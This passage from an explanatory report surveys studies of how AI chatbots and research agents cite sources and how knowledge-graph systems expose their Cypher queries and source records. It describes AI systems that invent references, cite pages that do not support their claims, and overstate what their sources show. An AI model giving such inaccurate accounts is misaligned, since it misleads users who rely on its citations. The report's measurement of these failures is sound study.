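| Builders finished the roof in May | Council newsletter | Work will continue until July |
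| Book drop by the back door | None | – |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Of the six citations, only the two links to the hours page do, so precision is 2/6, or 33 percent. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. One good source is enough for a claim to pass, so the two claims about opening hours pass and recall is 2/5, or 40 percent. A system that cites only when it is certain of a match will have high precision but may still leave most of its claims without a source.

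The table contains five faults: a source that does not exist, a real source that does not address the point, one that only partly supports the claim, one that contradicts it, and a claim with no citation. The fees page is harder to catch than the handbook because it is real, on topic and half right, whereas anyone who looks for the handbook will find that it does not exist.

### References to things that do not exist

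In 2023 a New York lawyer was sanctioned for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists this case, *Mata v. Avianca*, among several in which invented citations did real harm. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases from more than 40 countries that involved fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine citations that a law firm's AI tool produced were fictitious. In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

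A model that works from memory can invent a reference by combining a real author's name, a plausible title and a well-known journal. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science and searched for every title. Half of the 331,809 references did not match a real paper. The rate was 14 percent for a DeepSeek model, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 51 percent for GPT-5 and 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was highest for recent work, rising from 28 percent of the references that the models dated to 2000 to 99 percent of those they dated to 2025, a year that their training had barely covered.

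These rates come from a demanding task in which each model had to list ten to thirty references, whether or not it could produce that many real ones. They would not apply to a request for one famous paper. All 13 models also date from 2025 or earlier. On the other hand, the check compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and the wrong authors passed.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test set that includes such partial errors. They changed a keyword in a real title, added a made-up author, changed the year, or attached another paper's identifier. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72 percent of these fakes and 72 percent of the fakes the researchers had collected from real manuscripts.

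Some invented references get published. Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, and spent a month reviewing the suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 739 bad references in 604 papers, about 1 percent of the total. The share of affected papers averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. AI cannot account for all of the bad references, because papers from before ChatGPT contain them too. One security paper published in 2022 cites a talk that does not appear in the conference's proceedings. More authors letting a model write their reference lists could explain the rise in 2025, but the researchers could not tell which references a model wrote.

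Chatbots are also unreliable at checking whether a reference is real. When the 13 models sorted 50 valid and 50 invalid references with web search switched on, they got 38 percent right on average, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Systems built around web search invent fewer sources. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten such systems, most of them from 2025. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 3 percent of its links. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which gave about 113 links per question, invented 13 percent. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a link to a real page that has since gone offline would also count as invented if the archive never saved the page.

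Dead links are at least easy to find automatically. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a small link-testing program and let them correct their own answers. Confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent for all three. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, often because sites block automated visitors.

A working link may still lead to an irrelevant source. *BizSage* (2026), which compares its own research system with others, reports only seven invented references from two rival systems, but roughly 40 percent of the genuine references from one of them came from unrelated fields.

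### Long reports by research agents

A research agent runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. Even before these agents existed, cited sources did not always support the claims attached to them. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) traces this finding to a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited research agents and search engines that write answers, and found citation accuracy between 40 and 80 percent.

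In spring 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 newer models as research agents (*Cited but Not Verified*). They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
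| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Cited links nearly always look right when a reader clicks them, so this quick check misses most of the failures. Newer model versions were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 (58.7 against 51.8 percent), but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower than their predecessors.

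The last column probably understates support. The model that judged topics received at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact check used the same extract, it would have missed any support elsewhere on the page. The judge also failed every claim it was uncertain about. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the writer may not have meant it to cover. The sample size is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues mention 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of 1/30, so each model may have answered only 30.

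They also varied how many times an agent could search or open a page. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload. But an agent that can search only twice presumably also attempts less, so the longer reports may have contained harder claims.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of three open-source research systems to find where claims lose the support of their sources. Each system uses some models to search and summarize, others to write notes, and an "orchestrator" to assemble the report. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit.

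MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both did badly, but mostly for different reasons. Only about 11 percent of MS-Agent's errors were statements that went beyond the material its models had received. Most were bookkeeping errors, such as citing the system's internal notes instead of web pages, and as a result readers often cannot trace a claim that does have a source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95 percent of the errors were statements with no basis in the material its model had received, typically a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it.

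Components of these systems that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of cases. An AI-Q component that summarized all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62 percent. *GauntletScore* quotes a similar range for single documents from a leaderboard run by Vectara, where the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported material in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of their summaries in October 2026. Merging sources seems to cause more errors than reading them one at a time, although AI-Q also used a weaker model for the merging.

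Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent and precision from 87.6 to 91.0 percent. The standard errors were two to four points, so some of that gain could be chance. Before the change, most of the links AI-Q gave were good, but about a third of the sentences that needed support did not have enough.

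### Claims that go further than their sources

The checks described so far are yes-or-no judgments of whether a page supports a claim. A conclusion drawn from twenty papers can pass such a check because three of them support it, even if five others limit it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call it smoothing when a claim has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole.

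For this measurement, one model picked out a report's main conclusions. A second model searched all the documents the report cited for evidence supporting each conclusion, and a third looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 as the threshold for materially misleading.

On one set of 65 research questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or worse, compared with 52 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 percent of Gemini Deep Research's. Scores of 5 were rare for every system. In one report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, either Claude or GPT recommended never permanently freezing stored knowledge, even though the cited papers included evidence that freezing works.

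When the agent received the full text of those papers and an instruction to match its claims to the evidence, it listed freezing as one of several options.

These scores are imprecise. Two people who rated the same 73 claims gave identical scores for 58 percent of them, and one of the two agreed with the judge model on 62 percent of the claims it scored 3 or worse. The large gap between Gemini and the GPT models is probably real despite this disagreement, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. People also overstate what sources say, although machines seem more prone to it. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Peters and Chin-Yee, in which AI summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralize.

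One cause is that the agents do not open most of the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on search results, where Luna typically saw an extract of 585 characters. Those extracts rarely include a paper's qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again under different conditions, and counted the conclusions that scored 3 or worse.

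| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and an instruction to match claims to evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the pages it had cited | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and the instruction | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone helped Luna much, but together they more than halved the problem for both models. The rewritten reports were longer, so the models did not achieve this by writing less.

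### Two audits of the same product

Two large audits of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, produced very different results in 2026. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April by entering trending searches, about half of them on sport. It split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11 percent lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 percent and gave conflicting information on 1.4 percent. One overview listed tickets for the Coachella festival as available on the site AXS, which none of its sources mention. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

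Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions in September and examined the AI-generated overviews they received. An automatic judge rated 47.1 percent of the 12,175 cited statements they could check as supported by their sources. After correcting for the judge's errors, the researchers estimated the share at 56.7 percent. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommends. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual claims with no citation. Overviews without any sources were most common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk, at 17.6 percent.

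The share of unsupported claims was 11 percent in the spring audit and about 43 percent in the autumn one. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions, which averaged 44 words, and their stricter judge as reasons for the difference. In the spring audit, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also checked each claim against every page that the overview cited, eight on average, and accepted a match in broader or vaguer terms. Agnoli and colleagues checked each claim only against the pages cited for it, so a claim with the wrong link beside it could pass the spring audit and fail the autumn one. These figures don't show that Google's summaries got worse between April and September.

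Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the medical advice in the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The grades were unrelated to how well the cited sources supported the claims.

### How far to trust the judges

Nearly all of these audits rely on a model to decide what counts as support, and its errors can shift a result a long way. Agnoli and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 100 statements. People found support for 67 of them, and the judge recognized 51 of those. Of the 33 that people rejected, the judge wrongly accepted 3. If p is the true share of supported statements, the judge should report

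(51/67) × p + (3/33) × (1 − p)

It reported 0.471, which gives the corrected figure above, p = 0.567. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 69 percent.

Other judges have better reported results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that people agreed with their judge on 98 of 100 verdicts. But those people worked from the references the judge had picked out, so they might have missed support that the judge had overlooked elsewhere. Hirsch and colleagues, who sorted errors into several types, report 76 percent agreement on 50 sentences.

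The PwC team later tested the judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They planted errors in a long report and had eight models judge 624 pairs of claims and sources. One planted error described the Taylor series, a mathematical formula, as a finite sum and cited a textbook page that defines it as an infinite one. On factual support, the judges' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Expensive models had no clear advantage over cheap ones.

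Even this may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the labels began as the votes of six models, two of which were among the eight being tested. A person then reviewed the labels. In the 115 cases where the six had disagreed about support, each model matched the person's decision only 43 to 67 percent of the time. Judges with similar overall accuracy also differed in whether they tended to accept bad citations or reject good ones, so the choice of judge can raise or lower a system's score.

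### Why the scores do not form a league table

How an auditor splits an answer affects the score as much as the choice of judge does. The library answer has five claims, and its sources fully support two of them. Both are in the first of its three sentences, which also contains the faulty claim about late books. An auditor who scores each claim would give the answer 40 percent, while one who requires support for whole sentences would give it 0 percent.

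Extracting claims from an answer also misses some of them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery checked 100 overviews by hand and found that their extraction model had missed 17 percent of the facts. The missed facts are probably much like the others, but the audit did not test them. In the extreme case where none were supported, the unsupported share would rise from 11 percent to about 26 percent.

Measuring this rate also requires choosing what to divide by. Suppose the library's hours page also mentions the book drop, but the answer gives no citation for it.

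| Rule | Score for the library answer |
|---|---|
| Score each citation separately, as Onweller and colleagues do | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Score each claim and fail those without a citation | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Leave out claims without a citation, as Agnoli and colleagues do | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Check each claim against every page the answer cites, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery do | 3 of 5 (60%) |

All four scores are defensible, and they describe the same answer. Models can be compared safely only within one audit, where the questions, the judge and the rules stay fixed. No audit has given old and new models the same test over the whole period since 2023, so it is hard to say whether systems have improved.

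Even researchers sometimes confuse the share of responses that lack full support with the share of statements that are unsupported. SourceCheckup, a study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues (2025), is one of the most widely quoted audits. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that it found 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models lacked full support, and that about 30 percent of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery give the 50 to 90 percent range as a share of statements, which would be far worse and does not fit the figure for GPT-4o. A response lacks full support if any one of its statements is unsupported. If each response makes ten statements, and each statement independently has a 90 percent chance of being supported, about 65 percent of responses will contain at least one unsupported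 statement.

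## What does showing the query and the source nodes reveal?

Audits of web citations compare one piece of prose with another, and careful people disagree about whether a page supports a sentence. A system that answers from a database can show its user the query it ran and the records that came back. This evidence is more exact, and anyone with access can rerun the query and get the same records. The uncertain steps are the ones before and after the query runs, when a language model turns the question into a query and the records into sentences.

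### A graph with five nodes

Suppose the town's library keeps a small knowledge graph whose nodes are two branches, two books and one author, connected by five edges.

| Edge | From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Central | HOLDS | *Beloved* |
| r2 | Central | HOLDS | *Jazz* |
| r3 | Northside | HOLDS | *Jazz* |
| r4 | *Beloved* | WRITTEN_BY | Toni Morrison |
| r5 | *Jazz* | WRITTEN_BY | Toni Morrison |

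A resident asks which branches have a book by Toni Morrison. Cypher is a language for writing queries to graph databases, comparable to SQL for tables. In Cypher the question becomes:

```
MATCH (b:Branch)-[:HOLDS]->(k:Book)-[:WRITTEN_BY]->(a:Author {name: "Toni Morrison"})
RETURN DISTINCT b.name
```

Round brackets enclose nodes, and arrows stand for edges. The query finds every branch that holds a book by Toni Morrison and lists each branch's name once. Three combinations of nodes fit the pattern: Central with *Beloved*, Central with *Jazz*, and Northside with *Jazz*. DISTINCT removes the repeated Central, so the database returns Central and Northside.

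Small mistakes in the query change the result without causing an error. If the first arrow points the other way, the database returns nothing, because no book holds a branch. If the last line reads `RETURN count(b)`, the result is 3, although only two branches have such a book.

### From a question to an answer in FactFinder

*Fact Finder* (Steinigen, Teucher and colleagues, 2024) describes a question-answering system for life scientists that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS built with Bayer, the drug and crop-science company. FactFinder draws its answers from PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph with more than 100,000 nodes and about four million edges, which link diseases to drugs, genes and symptoms. In one example, the system looks up the diseases associated with the gene PINK1.

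| Step | Example | Performed by |
|---|---|---|
| Match names in the question to the graph's terms (optional) | "Alcohol" becomes "ethanol" | Name-matching program |
| Write a Cypher query | Find every disease that an "associated with" edge links to PINK1 | Language model |
| Edit the query | "PINK1" becomes "pink1", because the graph stores names in lower case | Fixed rules |
| Run the query | The names and ID numbers of the diseases | Database |
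| Write the answer | Sentences that list the diseases | Language model |
| Write a second query | The same search, but returning the gene and the edges as well | Language model |
| Run the second query and draw the result | A diagram that links PINK1 to each disease | Database and drawing program |

The model writes the query from the question and the graph's schema, which lists the kinds of nodes and edges in the graph. If the question can't be answered with this schema, the model returns an explanation instead of a query. Once the query has run, the model receives the question and the returned records, with an instruction to use only these in its answer. The user can see the answer, the query, the records and the diagram.

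The database's part is deterministic, so the same query on the same data returns the same records unless the query leaves a choice open, for example by requesting one result when several are tied. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, contrast this with systems that search a graph by comparing vectors, where a user can inspect the similarity scores but not how the system arrived at them. They write that an explicit query would expose "an auditable, deterministic path from data to answer".

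A query can return the same records every time and still not match what the user asked. In an example from the same paper, a user asks which authors "graphclust" has. The model writes a query for a publication of that name, and the database finds none. The user explains that graphclust is a software package, and a new query returns its author. Rerunning the first query would have given the same empty result. But that query was displayed and contained the word "Publication", so a user who could read it could see what had gone wrong.

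Fixed rules can also change what a question means. Some nodes in PrimeKG are subtypes of others, and one of FactFinder's rules replaces a subtype in the query with its parent to make the result complete. A researcher who asks about one form of a disease may get an answer about the wider group. Another rule looks up synonyms, partly in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, so its output can change when Wikidata does. The public code for *Fact Finder* lists Bayer's own synonym service as internal and optional, so outsiders cannot inspect every substitution.

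### What the 2024 results measured

Steinigen and colleagues tested FactFinder in a 2024 paper, using models from that year, and presented it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They wrote 69 medical questions, each with a reference query, and compared the nodes that the generated and reference queries returned. With GPT-4o, precision (the share of returned nodes that were expected) was 77.5 percent, and recall (the share of expected nodes that were returned) was 77.8 percent.

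They then had a language model compare written answers with the records behind them. It judged 89 percent of the answers correct, meaning they contained only facts from the records, and 80 percent complete, meaning they left none of those facts out. They do not report how many answers the model judged. The exact percentages, 89.13 and 80.43, match 41 and 37 answers out of 46, and 46 is the only total up to 69 that fits.

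FactFinder's 78 percent precision measures how many of the returned nodes were correct, so multiplying it by 89 percent doesn't give the share of answers that were right. Average precision would be 78 percent if 54 of the 69 queries returned exactly the right nodes and the other 15 returned only wrong ones, and most of the answers could then be right. It would also be 78 percent if every query returned a list in which 78 percent of the nodes belonged, but then every answer based faithfully on its list would contain errors.

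The 89 percent also has a different baseline, because an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the records the query fetched, even if those were the wrong ones. Multiplying would also assume that the two kinds of error are independent, but a question with a long list of results is probably harder both to query and to write up.

A wrong query doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because the model may notice that the records are irrelevant. To test this, Steinigen and colleagues switched off query generation and supplied a wrong query for each question. GPT-4o declined to answer in 65 of 69 cases, expressed uncertainty in one and gave a full answer in three. The full answers mostly involved counts, yes-or-no results and long lists, and a bare count such as "7" contains no sign that the query was wrong. The overall result is good, but the records had nothing to do with the questions,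 and a model's own mistakes are usually closer to correct. For example, when asked which epilepsy drugs people with hypertension should avoid, a model might query for drugs that treat both conditions and get a plausible list of drug names.

The paper also reports that FactFinder gave more correct answers than a language model alone in 94 percent of cases. Correctness here means agreement with the graph, which the other model never saw, so the design of the comparison favours FactFinder.

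### How often models write the right query now

Models have improved since then. CypherBench has 2,348 test questions about seven graphs, on subjects such as films, politics and basketball. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 61.6 percent correctly. Chen and Ozsoy (2026), in *CypherGuard*, gave the original prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 71.8 percent correctly.

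Chen and Ozsoy then add checks between the model and the database. The model receives rules and worked examples before it writes a query. A program corrects arrows in the query that contradict the schema. If the query raises an error, the model receives the error message and rewrites the query. If the query returns nothing, the program tries reversing its arrows, then looks up how the graph spells the names in the query. For example, a query about films from the "United States" finds nothing when the graph stores the country as "United States of America", so the program gives the model the stored name for a second attempt. With these checks, Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.7 percent on CypherBench. On a test set from the database company Neo4j, the same method raised its score only from 56.6 to 62.5 percent.

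Those scores require the result to match the reference exactly. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni, 2026) gives partial credit because reference queries sometimes return more than the question requests. For example, one question asks only for pieces of equipment, but its reference query also returns each piece's type. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both averaged about 78.5 percent over 21 test sets from four benchmarks. They scored 88 to 89 percent on CypherBench and 63 to 65 percent on the hardest benchmark. Both models ran with reasoning switched off, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

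SQL generation has been tested for longer, but its scores are no easier to interpret. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could try up to eight queries before giving a final one. It got 77.3 percent of 796 questions right on BIRD, a benchmark of large real databases, and 97.4 percent of 227 questions about databases published after the model's training.

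Memorizing the test would have the opposite effect on the scores. Without seeing a schema, Opus reproduced 48 to 92 percent of the reference queries in three public test collections word for word, which should help on the old questions but not on the new ones. Faulty answer keys may partly explain the difference. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8 percent of the examples in one part of BIRD and in 62.8 percent of 121 examples from a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. One question was about grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counted kindergarten pupils. After Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD examples, one system's score on that sample rose from 62 to 81 percent. However, they audited a different part of BIRD from the one Memon and colleagues used, and the 227 new questions may just be easier.

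Performance on a company's own data is harder to predict. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) reports 91.7 percent on 900 questions about a company database with deeply nested records, where three other systems scored between 27 and 37 percent. Pham, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *From SQL to Knowledge Graphs*, report 85.6 percent on 1,081 questions about a finance company's data, which their agents had first converted into a graph. In both cases the researchers tested their own system on their own questions, so the results show what a tailored system can reach but are not a reliable guide to what a buyer would get.

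### Queries that run and are wrong

Most wrong queries no longer fail visibly. *PIPE-Cypher* (Ranganath and Raghavendra, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 296 questions about financial and social-network graphs. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) tested models on writing queries for MongoDB, a database that stores documents. The table compares both papers' results with those of the smaller model that Chen and Ozsoy tested without their checks.

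| Model and test | Query is valid | Result is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Ranganath and Raghavendra | 96.3% (parses) | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Chen and Ozsoy | 93.5% (runs) | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, *AptMQL-Bench* | about 98.5% (runs) | 57.4%, or 70.3% with expert hints |

In the middle row, 30 percent of all queries ran without an error and still gave a wrong or empty result.

Chen and Ozsoy give the example of asking how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. Diplomatic relations are mutual, so a model naturally writes a query pattern without a direction. The graph, however, stores each relation as two edges, one in each direction, so the query counts every partner twice. The query looks correct and the count is plausible, so even an expert reading the query would miss the error without knowing how the graph stores this relation. Chen and Ozsoy's program detects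 the error by measuring how many of these edges have a counterpart in the opposite direction, which is 95.2 percent.

A displayed query shows what the system asked the database, but not whether the data has the structure the query assumes. An interface could reduce this problem by listing the records behind a count, since users would easily notice if every country appeared twice.

### Which records a result depends on

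The resident's query returns only the names of two branches, without the books or the edges that connect them to the author. FactFinder's first query about PINK1 likewise returns diseases and no edges, so there is nothing to draw. This is why the system needs a second query. For the library, it would be:

```
MATCH (b:Branch)-[h:HOLDS]->(k:Book)-[w:WRITTEN_BY]->(a:Author {name: "Toni Morrison"})
RETURN b, h, k, w, a
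```

The pattern is the same, but each edge now has a name and the last line returns everything. An ordinary program could make this change for simple queries, but FactFinder uses a language model, instructed to return all nodes and edges in the original query. If the model does this correctly, the diagram shows the edges that the first query followed, which are better evidence of where the answer came from than a page found afterwards because it agreed with the answer. If the model drops a condition or alters a relation, the diagram shows records that the answer did not depend on. Steinigen and colleagues don't describe a step that compares the two queries' results or measure how often those results differ.

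Even a correct diagram of all five edges doesn't show which of them must occur together. Database researchers studied this problem, which they called provenance, long before language models wrote queries. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished the data that influenced whether a result exists from the location a value was copied from. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added a way to record how the data was combined. The theory deals with rows in tables, so this example treats each edge as a row.

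| Result | Records that suffice (why) | Source of the value (where) | Combination (how) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | r1 and r4, or r2 and r5 | The name stored in the Central node | r1 × r4 + r2 × r5 |
| Northside | r3 and r5 | The name stored in the Northside node | r3 × r5 |

In the last column, × means that the query used the records together, and + separates alternative ways of reaching the same result. Green and colleagues show that one such formula can be used for several purposes. For example, replacing every record in the formulas with 1 gives 2 for Central and 1 for Northside, the number of times each name appears before DISTINCT removes the repetition. Their sum is the false count of three.

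The formula also shows what happens when a record turns out to be wrong. Suppose the library's copies of *Jazz* are in fact a history of jazz by another author, so r5 is false. Northside then drops out of the answer, and Central stays because of *Beloved*. If each record independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that Northside belongs in the answer is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For Central, which has two separate routes, it is

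1 − (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.96

A plain list of contributing records does not show how a result depends on each record. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results have the same two records on their lists, but the first could come from one record alone and the second from the other alone, so an error in either record would affect the two results differently.

The same example shows how much easier it is to trace influence in a database than in a language model. Central stays in the result when any single edge is removed, so an engineer who tested the edges one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered, as with the library's hours page and the council newsletter. The formula lists both routes without rerunning the query, because every operation in the query is explicit. Nobody can write such a formula for the step in which a model turns the records into prose.

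Provenance can depend on how the query is written, and a model may write it differently each time. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives the example of a travel site that stores each agency's name in two tables, one of agencies and one of tours. Two queries for agencies with boat trips always return the same results, but one copies the name from the agencies table and the other from the tours table. An interface that highlights the source cell could therefore highlight a different cell the next time it gives the same answer. The smallest sets of records sufficient to produce the answer are the same for equivalent queries, so they are safer to display.

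Green and colleagues' formulas cover queries that select, join and merge records, but not queries that subtract some records from others. FactFinder's users can make such a query by asking which genes the drug amobarbital targets but lamotrigine does not, and the system finds four. For each gene, the evidence is an edge from amobarbital and the absence of an edge from lamotrigine. A diagram can show the amobarbital edge but has no node or edge to represent the absence. The lamotrigine edge may also be missing only because nobody recorded the relation.

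### What a source node contains

Provenance theory takes the records as its starting point. Whether a reader can stop there depends on who or what wrote them.

PrimeKG is a curated graph that combines 20 medical resources. FactFinder's diagram can show that PrimeKG links a drug to a disease, but it does not show the study or drug label behind the link, so a reader has to trust the curators or look further. The curators' choices also affect the answers. PrimeKG treats a gene and its protein as a single node, and Steinigen and colleagues found that this could lead GPT-4o to the wrong relation when the name-matching step was switched on.

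Other systems store passages of text as nodes and connect them to documents, topics or people. The program uses the graph to find a passage, but a reader who opens the node sees the words of the original document and can check them as they would any quoted source.

In GraphRAG, which Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, a language model builds the graph by extracting people, places and things, and the relations between them, from the documents. A program then divides the graph into communities of closely connected nodes, and the model summarizes these communities to answer questions. GraphRAG doesn't need a hand-built database, but according to Steinigen and colleagues it struggles with complex questions that span several communities.

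Suppose a model builds such a graph from the library's website, mistakes the Friday closing time for the Saturday one, and stores a node with the text "Central closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays". A chatbot later answers "5 p.m." and displays this node as its source. The node supports the answer word for word, the answer depended on it, and a provenance formula would list it as sufficient. The model made the mistake while building the graph, before anyone asked the question, and the reader can find it only by following a link from the node to the library's page.

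A program can easily save such links while the model is extracting the nodes. Without them, it can only search for a document that agrees with the node, which may not be the one the node came from. Links help less with a summary of a whole community, because they may lead to dozens of documents, none of which contains the summary's claim in full. Hirsch and colleagues' audit of research agents suggests that it is risky to have summaries that are hard to trace, because the component that summarized many pages together made mistakes far more often than those that handled one document at a time.

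## Can someone who cannot read a query language check the query?

A database returns genuine records even when the query doesn't match the user's question, so anyone relying on the answer has to judge whether the query expresses what they meant. Steinigen and colleagues write that the Cypher query on FactFinder's screen lets "expert users" assess how well the model understood the question. But they built FactFinder for medical and crop researchers, who may be experts on epilepsy drugs without knowing any Cypher.

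Some systems therefore add a plain-language description of the query. This helps only if the description matches what the query does and lets the reader tell when something is wrong.

### An accurate explanation of the wrong query

In the "graphclust" example from Pusch and colleagues, the user meant a software package, but the model generated a query for a publication, and the query returned no results. The model also output a three-step explanation of the query: find the publication called graphclust, follow its links to authors, and return their names. The output also described the pattern as "sensible" because publications have authors.

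The three steps accurately described the query, but only the user could know that it was the wrong one. The user had two clues, the empty result and the word "publication" in the explanation. Scientists often publish an article about their software under the same name. If the graph had also contained an article called "graphclust", the first query would have returned that article's authors, and the word "publication" would have been the only clue. A user who just wanted the names could easily have missed it.

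The model's output also included a note that some graphs store the link in the opposite direction, from author to publication, but that the direction in the query was "equally valid". That is true of graphs in general, but a query on a particular graph usually finds results only if it follows the stored direction. The model could not check which direction was stored, because its instructions for explaining a query included neither the graph's schema nor the user's question.

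### What a plain description can reveal

The library's data can show which faults a layperson might notice. Suppose a resident asks about branches that have books by Toni Morrison, and the system describes each faulty query accurately. One fault is a bad join. A join combines rows from two tables wherever the values in chosen columns match.

| Fault in the query | Accurate description | What could alert the resident |
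|---|---|---|
| It treats the author's name as a title | "Find branches that hold a book titled Toni Morrison" | The word "titled" |
| It ignores the resident's request for branches open on Saturdays | "Find branches that hold a book by Toni Morrison" | The missing Saturday |
| It reverses a relation | "Find branches that a book holds" | The odd wording, or an empty result |
| It joins books to authors on the wrong column | "Combine the books table with the authors table" | Wrong books in the result, if the resident knows the author's work |
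| It counts a branch once for each book | "Count the branches that hold a book by Toni Morrison" | The answer "3", if the resident knows that the town has two branches |

The resident knows what they asked, so they can catch a wrong title or a missing condition by comparing the description with the question. A bad join or a repeated count is harder to catch because it depends on how the database stores its records, and the description still sounds right. The resident can detect such an error only if the result contradicts something they already know. The same would be true of the double count of Germany's diplomatic relations that Chen and Ozsoy describe.

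### How accurately models explain queries

The table above applies only if every description is accurate. To test how accurate such descriptions are, Pusch and colleagues wrote 90 Cypher queries about an invented film database and planted a fault in 75 of them. They asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 to explain each query step by step, summarize it in a sentence or two, and point out anything wrong.

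| Model | Summary accurate and complete (90 queries) | Planted fault flagged (75 queries) | False alarm (15 sound queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 77% | 88% | 7% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 73% | 89% | 0% |
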